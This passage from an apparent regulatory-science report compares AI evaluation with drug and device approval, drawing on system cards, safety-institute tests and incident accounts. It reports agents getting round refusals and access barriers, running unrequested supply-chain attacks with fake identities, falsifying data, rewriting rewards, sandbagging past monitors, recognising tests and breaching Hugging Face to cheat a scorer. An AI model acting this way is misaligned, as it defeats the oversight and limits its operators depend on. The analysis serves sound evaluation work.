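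According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and experts should review them before anyone uses them for policy. The paper predicts that adoption will take about a decade, as it did for similar rules on openness in other sciences.

### Why a medical device is easier to test

In August 2026 the FDA's centre for medical devices published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as programs that advise patients or suggest treatments to doctors. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper doesn't commit the agency to anything, but it proposes a way to test products that accept any question and may answer it differently each time. Because nobody can test every input, the FDA would assess such a device somewhat as a medical school assesses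 a doctor.

Assessment would have two stages. Benchmarking would test the device's knowledge, safety, communication and ability to cope with unfamiliar cases, without involving patients. Clinical confirmation would then show that it performs as intended in real or realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, this could mean running the device on old patient records, letting it work alongside doctors without affecting care, having actors play patients, or holding a randomised trial.

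The main weakness of the first stage is that a good benchmark score is only a surrogate. The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks whether good performance carries over to patients. For example, a program that advises when to seek urgent care might pass its benchmark but send too many heart attack patients home. A study comparing its advice with later diagnoses can reveal this.

That check is possible because the device has a stated use, which determines most of the trial's design, including which patients to recruit, what care to compare the device with, and which outcome to count. Doctors already record this outcome, and it occurs often enough to measure. An ethics committee can approve the study because the device is meant to help the people in it. As with a drug, a weak trial also counts against the maker.

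Some of the companies affected want the stated use to matter even more. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, writing on behalf of businesses that include device makers, objects to judging a device's general "competency" and asks for tests of the specific tasks it is meant to perform. The Chamber has an interest in narrower tests, but the science supports it on this point, because a trial can confirm performance only on a defined task.

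A general-purpose model has no single defined use. The same model may write a school's timetable and answer a chemist's questions, and the use that most worries regulators is one the developer forbids. Researchers can benchmark a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, but confirming the risk as a clinical trial would means observing whether people use the model to do harm. Uplift trials with harmless tasks partly fill that gap, though each covers only one type of user and one type of task.

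The FDA paper also considers accepting more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, with regular repeat benchmarks and doctors reviewing samples of the device's work. This suits errors that occur one patient at a time, because a hospital can notice a pattern and switch the device off. It also suits frequent, limited harms from a general-purpose model, such as bad legal advice. Monitoring may be too late for a weapon that could kill thousands, because the first confirmed case might be the disaster.

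## Tests of how a model tends to behave

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's help. A model that works on its own could also cause harm that nobody intended, for example by breaking into a computer that its user never asked it to touch. Testers use propensity evaluations to find out how readily a model would do this. They set up a scenario in which the model could deceive someone, exceed its instructions or cheat at its task, then run it many times and count how often the model does so.

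OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of how an agent responds to a refusal. An agent doing office work asks to run a command outside its permitted area, and a second model that checks such requests refuses and tells it not to try anything similar. The agent can then stop or look for a safer way to do the job. OpenAI counts it as a failure if the agent instead tries much the same command again or exploits a weakness in the checking system. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying, and GPT-6 Astra never failed.

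### Why the rate depends on the scenarios

The system card reports several such tests, and the same model's results vary widely between them.

| Behaviour that OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying or getting round a refused request | 5% | 0% |
| Getting round a warning or access barrier at work | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits server during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
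| Following improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work for OpenAI's staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

If OpenAI combined the first two tests in equal parts, Sol's failure rate would be 34.5%. If nine runs in ten came from the first test, the same model's rate would be 10.9%.

A drug trial can enrol patients who resemble the people who will later take the drug, so the rate of side effects in the trial roughly predicts the rate among those people. Nobody knows the full range of situations an AI agent will meet or how common each one is, and testers look for situations likely to go wrong. OpenAI chose the hardest hacking tasks for one test and repeatedly revised the message-board test to bring out the behaviour. A regulator therefore can't predict the number of incidents by multiplying the rates in these tests by the number of users.

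Small changes to a scenario can also greatly change how often a model misbehaves. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, its true falsification rate with that prompt is probably below 0.015%. Which figure applies to real research depends on whether researchers include such an explanation.

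Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied this sensitivity in *Propensity Inference*, measuring how 12 features of a test environment changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour across 23 models and 11 environments. Six of the features were strategic, meaning roughly that they would matter to an agent pursuing a goal, and six were not. The two groups explained about equal amounts of the behaviour, so knowing what a model is trying to achieve would not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. The researchers also found some evidence that models are becoming more sensitive to conflicts between goals.

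They took precautions against circular analysis, which generally means choosing cases for the results they give and then reporting those results as a finding. A regulator would need the same protection. It could require testers to develop scenarios on one set of models or runs, fix the scenarios and scoring, and then measure how often the behavior occurs on another set.

### Evidence on loss of control

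The most serious concern about how a model tends to behave is that it might escape its developers' control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of this risk, covering models released up to mid-2025. They define loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does, and they focus on systems that resist correction.

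From published accounts of how this could happen, they took eight properties that would contribute to it:

- acting autonomously
- copying itself without help
- pursuing an unintended goal that training failed to expose
- persuading people
- exploiting flaws in its reward
- resisting shutdown
- understanding its own situation
- deceiving people strategically

The review deals mostly with capabilities, because research on propensities is sparse, but several of these properties involve both.

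Three of the authors rated each study on construct validity, external validity and content validity (whether a test covers the whole property). They rated each kind as reasonable, a reason for caution, or insufficient. To count as strong evidence, a study needed at least two reasonable ratings and no insufficient ones. Only one study met that standard, and it found that models lacked awareness of their situation. No study had high external validity.

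Uuk and colleagues judged six of the eight properties, and loss of control as a whole, "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

Most of the studies of strategic deception told the model to pursue a goal or guided it strongly towards deception, so they do not show whether it would deceive people without such prompting. In a study of resistance to shutdown, testers gave 16 models scenarios in which only a harmful act would preserve their goal. The models may have been solving the problem they were set, rather than showing a general tendency to protect themselves. Uuk and colleagues also cite a comparison with 1970s research on apes and language, in which scientists read too much human-like thought into what the animals did.

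A finding that is harder to dismiss comes from a study that trained models on tasks that became progressively easier to cheat at. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward. This happened in fewer than 1% of runs, but further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it.

The ratings are uncertain. All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores, and stricter raters would have downgraded five of the six "weakly plausible" properties to "speculative", leaving only strategic deception as weakly plausible. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, so their cautious verdict does not come from choosing unimpressive studies.

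Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible tests of the most dangerous properties may never have high external validity. To learn whether a model would copy itself onto strangers' servers and resist removal, researchers would have to let it try on real servers. A responsible test contains the model, which makes the test less like real use, so the evidence would remain weak even if the danger were real. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn against treating weak evidence as evidence of low risk, and they want the evidence regulators expect to depend on the type of risk.

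That is a good argument for taking precautions, but it does not settle whether a model should be released. Evidence of safety has the same limit, so the regulator must still choose between refusing nearly every model and approving some on weak evidence.

### An attack that nobody requested

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, other language models produced the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity.

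*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported how often each model carried a supply-chain attack through to the end. Astra did so in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. The exercise had not called for such an attack, and the targets were outside its scope. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews.

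OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, gives a lower figure from AISI's testing. Astra carried out the unsanctioned behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains the difference between the 12% and the later 29.2%. A regulator would need to know whether the scenario, the model version or the scoring had changed.

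The result shows that, without these filters, Astra will sometimes attack outside targets without being asked to, at least in a simulation. Because the filters were off, the test describes the underlying model, not the product that the public uses. It is most relevant where the filters might be missing, as they would be if someone stole the weights. It does not mean that 29.2% of hacking exercises in real use would lead to an attack.

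The older models in AISI's comparison provide a reference for the rate, but the ranking of models can depend on the test. Astra exceeded its limits more often than Sol in AISI's test. In OpenAI's hacking test, in which a model could attack an off-limits server, Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Both tests gave the model very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack something outside them. If a regulator saw only one of the tests, its conclusion about which model was more likely to exceed its limits would depend on which test that was.

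Scoring also involves a judgement about permission. OpenAI reports that Astra asked for permission in 81% of cases, whereas Help Net Security reports that the two older models never asked. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Evaluators might disagree about whether such an attack is a clear violation or whether the reply made the instructions ambiguous. They must set the rule for such cases before the test, as they must for cheating on METR's tasks.

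Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew that no real system was at risk, the result is much weaker evidence about real use. But a model's belief that it is in a simulation is not a reliable safeguard. OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before exceeding their limits. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in one of its own tests acted against real people and organisations in July 2026.

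On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably require filters, monitoring and explicit limits in the instructions given to hacking agents. Explicit limits reduced the attack rate in AISI's scenario by about 97%, although 2 attacks in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 1.3%. To refuse release because of the attacks, the regulator would also need evidence that they occur in realistic settings and get past the product's safeguards.

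### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model can change its behaviour in response, which has no real counterpart in drug trials. Patients may guess which treatment they are taking, but the drug itself does not react to being tested. Comparing the model with another does not remove the problem, because the two may recognise the test at different rates.

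Testers usually measure this awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that the share of runs with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during experimental training. In Apollo's 2026 tests, described in the Astra system card, the share was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and 50.6% for Astra at maximum effort. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different models and tests, so they do not form a single trend.

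Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. The figures also show how quickly evidence can go out of date. Using evidence from models up to mid-2025, Uuk and colleagues judged only one property "weakly implausible", which was a model's awareness of its own situation. Recognising a test is only one part of that property, however.

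Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes for real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. If it recognises 95% of them, the rate is 0.5%, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

Excluding the runs in which the model mentions a test would correct this only if the model mentioned every test it recognised and the remaining scenarios were otherwise similar to the excluded ones. But the model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios it fails to recognise may be simpler, with fewer opportunities to misbehave.

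Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured rate of misbehavior, because a model that believes it is in a harmless practice environment may take risks it would avoid elsewhere. The bias could therefore run in opposite directions in Apollo's tests, where Astra rarely misbehaved, and in AISI's simulations, where it often did. A regulator cannot correct for the bias by adding a safety margin to the rate without knowing its direction.

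OpenAI tries to separate harmless remarks about a test from those that undermine its result. It uses another AI model to classify whether thoughts about oversight in the reasoning appear to have led to the behaviour, but acknowledges that this cannot establish cause. An experiment that varied only the signs that the model was being tested, and compared the resulting behaviour, would provide better evidence. When the system card was published, AISI was running follow-up experiments on how awareness of the simulation affected Astra.

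### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a capability evaluation could also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score could then be due to real inability, weak elicitation or sandbagging.

OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without being detected by monitors designed to catch such sandbagging. This does not show that Astra would underperform without being instructed to, but it does show that those monitors finding no sandbagging would not rule it out. A model's actions alone often cannot show whether it is sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake may look the same as an unintentional one.

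Models that withhold their ability could make a capability test much less reliable. In the earlier example, one model in ten was dangerous, and a test that caught 90% of the dangerous models reduced the chance of danger after a pass to about 1.2%. If half of the dangerous models withheld their ability, the test would catch only 45% of them. A model that passed would then have a 6% chance of being dangerous, but the regulator would see the same passing score as before.

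Evaluators can also test methods of detecting sandbagging with positive controls in which one team hides a skill and another searches for it. AISI evaluated ten such methods in one such exercise, called an auditing game. A model that began to underperform without instruction might be harder to catch than one instructed to do so, a limitation that also applies to tests with other planted skills.

### More realistic scenarios

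One proposed remedy is to make tests more like real use. For the coding test in the table above, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn from each, and had each model write a new one. Another AI model simulated the tools. A monitor then looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

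Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. If the tasks are independent, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the tasks came from real work, these rates come closer to a population estimate than those from invented scenarios. But the population is OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI considers the result more useful for judging internal risk than for judging the safety of public release.

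The simulation was also imperfect. Another AI model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for a perfect imitation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore does not seem to explain Astra's advantage, but the models may have been aware of the test without writing it down.

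Replaying ordinary work also rarely gives a model an opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Testers have to construct those scenarios, and longer tasks require more plausible details. OpenAI's method avoids some of this work by replaying only the last step, but it then cannot show where a model's choices would lead over a whole project.

A model can learn a lot about its testers even in a carefully controlled environment. AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and tried to hide information about itself. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. More capable models may find such clues more easily, so a scenario that seems realistic to one model may not seem realistic to its successor. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported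 that AISI had already tested a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December 2026.

AISI based its supply-chain scenario on behaviour from real incidents. This makes the scenario more relevant and gives testers a known problem to look for. AISI cautions that a full assessment also requires finding failures that earlier models have not shown, and there is not yet an established method for finding them.

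### Examining the model's reasoning and internals

Researchers can also look for signs of deception or test recognition in how a model reaches its answer, most simply by reading its written reasoning, as OpenAI and Apollo do. This has become less reliable with Astra. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain evidence of misbehaviour and that Astra had more control over what it wrote there. Astra could also complete many more tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI still concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol, but it expects to be significantly less confident that its current monitors can detect many forms of misbehaviour if the trend continues.

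Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the calculations inside a model. This might reveal that a model has recognised a test even when its written reasoning does not mention it. Uuk and colleagues doubt that internal evidence will be enough to predict behaviour in complex settings. They compare the problem to studying a virus, since knowing how a virus works does not tell scientists how it will spread through a population.

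For a regulator, an internal signal would be another surrogate endpoint. Researchers could check it on models trained to recognise tests or withhold abilities, and on models doing neither. They would still need evidence that the signal looks the same in a model that developed the behaviour without anyone training it to.

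## Repeat tests by outside evaluators

Most of the results described so far came from one team that tested a model over a few days or weeks. Before relying on such a result, a drug regulator would ask whether anyone else can get it. A rerun repeats the same test on the same model with the same settings, and shows whether the first result came from luck or a mistake in running the test. In an independent replication, a new team tests for the same ability with its own tasks and software, which can expose a flaw in the original test that a rerun would repeat. An AI regulator also needs evidence that the developer released the same model that the testers examined.

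### Three institutes and one model

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and these institutes cooperate in an international network. In late 2024 the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the same public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) reports the results. The benchmarks included GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, which tests reading, partly with questions that the text does not answer. SQuAD2.0's F1 score combines precision with completeness.

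| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the US score. After sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, the teams traced the difference to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to how the software extracted the final answer from the text. On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately prompted the model differently. The US team let it reason first and spent time improving the instructions, while the UK team gave it basic instructions and no examples.

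The gaps between institutes are far larger than the error margins of about half a point, so a regulator that saw only one report would have trusted its figure too much. With a pass mark of 95% on GSM8K, the model would have passed in Washington and failed in London, even after the corrections. The conditions for finding errors were also unusually good, because the model was open, the questions were public and the teams met weekly. If Singapore had run a private test on a closed model, other teams would have had little chance of finding the error.

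### Marking the same agents

A second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, the network's largest so far, tested agents (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

One part concerned fraud and leaks of private data. Singapore's institute gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages and ran each task once. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a harmful instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. Staff from the participating institutes and two AI judges marked the transcripts. The main exercise therefore tested whether markers agree, not whether separate teams would see the same behaviour.

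Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. When an agent began a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for complying in part, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without anonymising it. The human markers passed the two agents on 46% and 23% of tasks on average, so a regulator with a pass mark near those figures would have to specify who does the marking.

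The other part, on hacking, came closer to a rerun. The UK, EU and Australian teams ran two open models through the same set-up, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. On a set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 57% of them in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so on 49%. So for about half of the puzzles, a second attempt could have reversed the result of the first. Uncertainty about the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and hardly changed after that.

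Repeating the test also repeated its faults. Both models failed one puzzle in all ten attempts, and the transcripts showed an agent unable to download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary browser. In another puzzle, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". More reruns would have made these wrong results look more reliable. A team that wrote its own puzzles would not have repeated these mistakes, and FDA sometimes prefers two trials of different design for the same reason.

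Publishing the full analysis also lets readers catch mistakes. Seah and colleagues found that one model did worse at higher temperature settings, which make output more random, but they attributed the decline to the other model in their list of key findings.

### Ten attempts at a practice network

More realistic tests cost more to repeat. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, which the UK institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. The institute then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. It finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

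The success rate doubled from 3 in 10 runs to 6 in 10, but these counts alone cannot establish that the newer checkpoint was better. The exact 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and about 26% to 88% for 6. An unchanged model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three or fewer times in 27% of ten-attempt tests, and six or more times in 26%.

If the observed rates stayed at 30% and 60%, the two intervals would stop overlapping at about 50 attempts per checkpoint. A direct test of the difference would need only about 40 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for the laboratory trial. Each attempt may use 100 million tokens, so the 80 attempts could use 8 billion. The institute would need about 350 attempts per checkpoint to tell 30% from 40%.

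The institute had other evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier checkpoint had never done. Testers can also get more information from each attempt by counting the steps completed, which averaged 22 of 32 for the earlier checkpoint.

How many attempts a regulator needs depends on what its rule requires it to show. The first three successes were enough to show that the model can finish the attack at all, but ten attempts were too few to show whether either checkpoint succeeds more than half the time.

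### A developer and an outside evaluator

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well a model can help with problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its model o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested the same two models and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) explain the difference in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI asked for the single correct answer to each question, whereas SecureBio asked for every correct answer, which is harder. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

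The two organisations' results could support different decisions, though neither necessarily measured anything wrongly. A regulator that had already approved o1 could have read OpenAI's figures as evidence that o3 added no risk in virology, while SecureBio's figures suggest that it did. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so this was not concealment. SecureBio detected the improvement because it used a different method, whereas rerunning OpenAI's test would probably have produced equal scores for the two models again.

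### Access, time and information

Outside evaluators often lack the access they need to repeat tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query it with safety training and filters removed, and read its written reasoning | Its standing instructions, the topics left out of training, and its safeguards |
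| 2 | Also fine-tune it and see the probability it gives each possible next word | Also how the developer ran its own tests |
| 3 | Also inspect and alter its internal calculations | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data |

All three levels assume at least 20 business days of testing, the period listed as appropriate for most evaluations in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. In that time, evaluators can use their existing tools to find obvious problems, but they can rarely build new tests or rerun failed ones.

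Level 2 access would help most with repetition. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can learn how likely a short answer is without drawing hundreds of samples, which would make short tests cheaper to repeat. This would do little for a 32-step attack, in which each step depends on what happened before. Fine-tuning would let a new team check whether weak elicitation caused the developer's low score. Charnock and colleagues think level 2 access is unlikely to pose significant security risks, so they consider it clearly within developers' reach. Developers have already granted several parts of it in separate cases. Charnock and colleagues know of no closed model to which outside evaluators have had level 3 access.

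Developers have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts, and that evaluators can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. These answers are reasonable for a regulator with legal powers, but weaker for a small evaluator that depends on the developer's invitation. In one case, METR could not compare its findings with OpenAI's internal results and had only OpenAI's assurance that the two did not conflict.

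### Was it the same model?

If outside evaluators get more time, the developer may keep changing the model while they test it. Charnock and colleagues warn that after 20 business days the tested version may differ too much from the released one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that four of eight developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, ran their final safety tests on the version they released.

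A regulator could require the developer to stop changing the model before outside testing begins. It could also record a hash of the weights file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one number in the file would almost certainly change the hash. An inspector could later compute the hash of the file in use and compare it with the recorded one.

Matching weights would not prove that the product was the same. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of dangerous biology questions rose by almost 30% within three months because Google had added refusals to the interface that other software uses to reach the model. That change made the product safer without making it refuse more harmless questions. A developer could just as easily loosen such a filter after approval without changing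 the weights. The regulator's record would therefore have to cover the filters, the standing instructions and the numerical precision at which the developer runs the model.

The tests change as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* says that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones because graders, datasets and policies have changed. OpenAI therefore publishes figures for the latest versions of older models beside those for the new one. This allows a fair comparison between products, but it does not check the original result. To do that, evaluators would need lasting access to the original version of the model.

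### What a report has to contain

Outside evaluators can't repeat a test if the report leaves out how the testers ran it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists 28 reporting criteria in six groups: the threat, how the testers built and scored the test, elicitation, results, comparison with people, and interpretation. A report should give the exact model version, the safeguards in use, the number of runs and the margin of error. It should also state what result would have overturned its conclusion, and whether the testers registered this beforehand. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body, which vouches for it in the report.

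Reed and colleagues, who all helped write the standard, applied it to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria counted, but the reporting on any single test met far fewer. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a result that would have changed the developer's mind. All three reports predate the standard, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so they do not show how developers report now.

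These omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, and Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and roughly the same on the others. One of the comparisons favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

A regulator could refuse to review an application that does not meet the *STREAM* reporting standard. However, *STREAM* assesses only how a test is reported, so a useless test can fully meet it. Even with a complete report, outside evaluators may be unable to repeat the test if the model, scaffold and questions are private.

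### Registering a test before the model exists

Drug companies register a trial's analysis before they have any data, but AI testers can try a prompt on a released model, see the result, and then write down their plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way to prevent this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. A researcher uses existing models to settle the procedure, registers it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model to appear.

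Thomas and colleagues were concerned with research that uses AI models to label data, not with safety testing. They built two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. In the other, models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, and the later day should have been chosen half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a combination as producing a false effect if it missed the truth by three percentage points in the chosen direction. When a combination produced a false effect, the effect did not carry over to the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second.

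They also followed their own advice and registered the experiment in March 2026. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, only one did so on the first new model. Seven is a small sample, and the three-point threshold is low. With 100 pairs of diaries, a model guessing at random would cross it about three times in ten, so some of the false effects were probably due to chance and would tend to disappear in any new test.

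In a safety test, the same commitment would stop a developer from adjusting prompts until its model looked harmless, but it would need two changes. First, an outside evaluator or the regulator would have to write the plan, because a developer sees its own model months before anyone else. Second, the plan should fix a procedure instead of exact settings, because settings that elicit the best performance from one generation of models may elicit much less from the next, as McFadyen and colleagues found with token budgets. For example, testers might have ten days to improve the scaffold on practice tasks, followed by one scored attempt at the real ones.

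### Secret questions

Registration can be public while the questions remain secret, and evaluators have good reasons for secrecy. Models may memorise published questions, and a detailed test on making a virus could help someone make one. SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests and gives them only summary scores, so that they cannot tailor their models to particular tasks. It publishes its own reports where disclosure is appropriate, and corrects them when it finds errors.

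When test questions are secret, outsiders cannot find and correct faults in them, and the error rates in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath suggest that a test's creators miss many. Secrecy also makes a score hard to interpret. Reed and colleagues point out that readers of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 cannot tell whether its 33 private questions about biological weapons require planning or just the recall of facts.

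In an approval decision, the regulator most needs to keep the questions from the developer. It could have a second evaluator audit every question in confidence. It could also publish one typical question with the dangerous details removed, release questions on harmless subjects once it retires them, and keep a reserve that no developer has seen. If a model does much worse on the reserve than on older questions of equal difficulty, the older ones were probably in its training data. These measures would catch many of the faults that public scrutiny finds, provided the auditors are independent and the regulator publishes how many errors they found. Where the review is secret, as in the US process, outsiders cannot confirm either condition.

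## Incidents after testing, and whether the tests foresaw them

A test can give several teams the same result and still be a poor guide to what happens after release. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test's results match later events. An entrance exam has it if students with higher marks go on to do better in their courses. A regulator comes to trust an endpoint in much the same way, after seeing its results match later outcomes many times.

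### How medicine checks its trials

Medicine makes this check with reports of side effects and with trials after approval. *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) followed up the 20 new drugs that FDA approved in 2008. By 2013, five had a new or expanded boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. Later evidence reveals new risks even more often when FDA approves a drug early. Of 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, 36 later had a safety action, usually a new warning, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Half of those 36 had their first safety action within 2.2 years.

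Post-approval studies are a slow and incomplete check. For the drugs approved in 2008, firms had fulfilled 26 of 85 study commitments and submitted only eight more for review. FDA reported that most post-approval studies were on schedule in 2013 and 2014, but most of those were still pending or under way.

AI has no comparable system of follow-up, but there are detailed accounts of three sets of incidents from the summer of 2026. Like a doctor's case reports, these accounts can reveal unexpected dangers but cannot measure how common those dangers are.

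### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a very hard benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

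METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

Before the breach, METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of a METR report, states that among agents tested that winter, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. A regulator could therefore have expected the agents to cheat, but had much less reason to expect them to attack another company to do so. OpenAI built a test of that tendency only after the breach.

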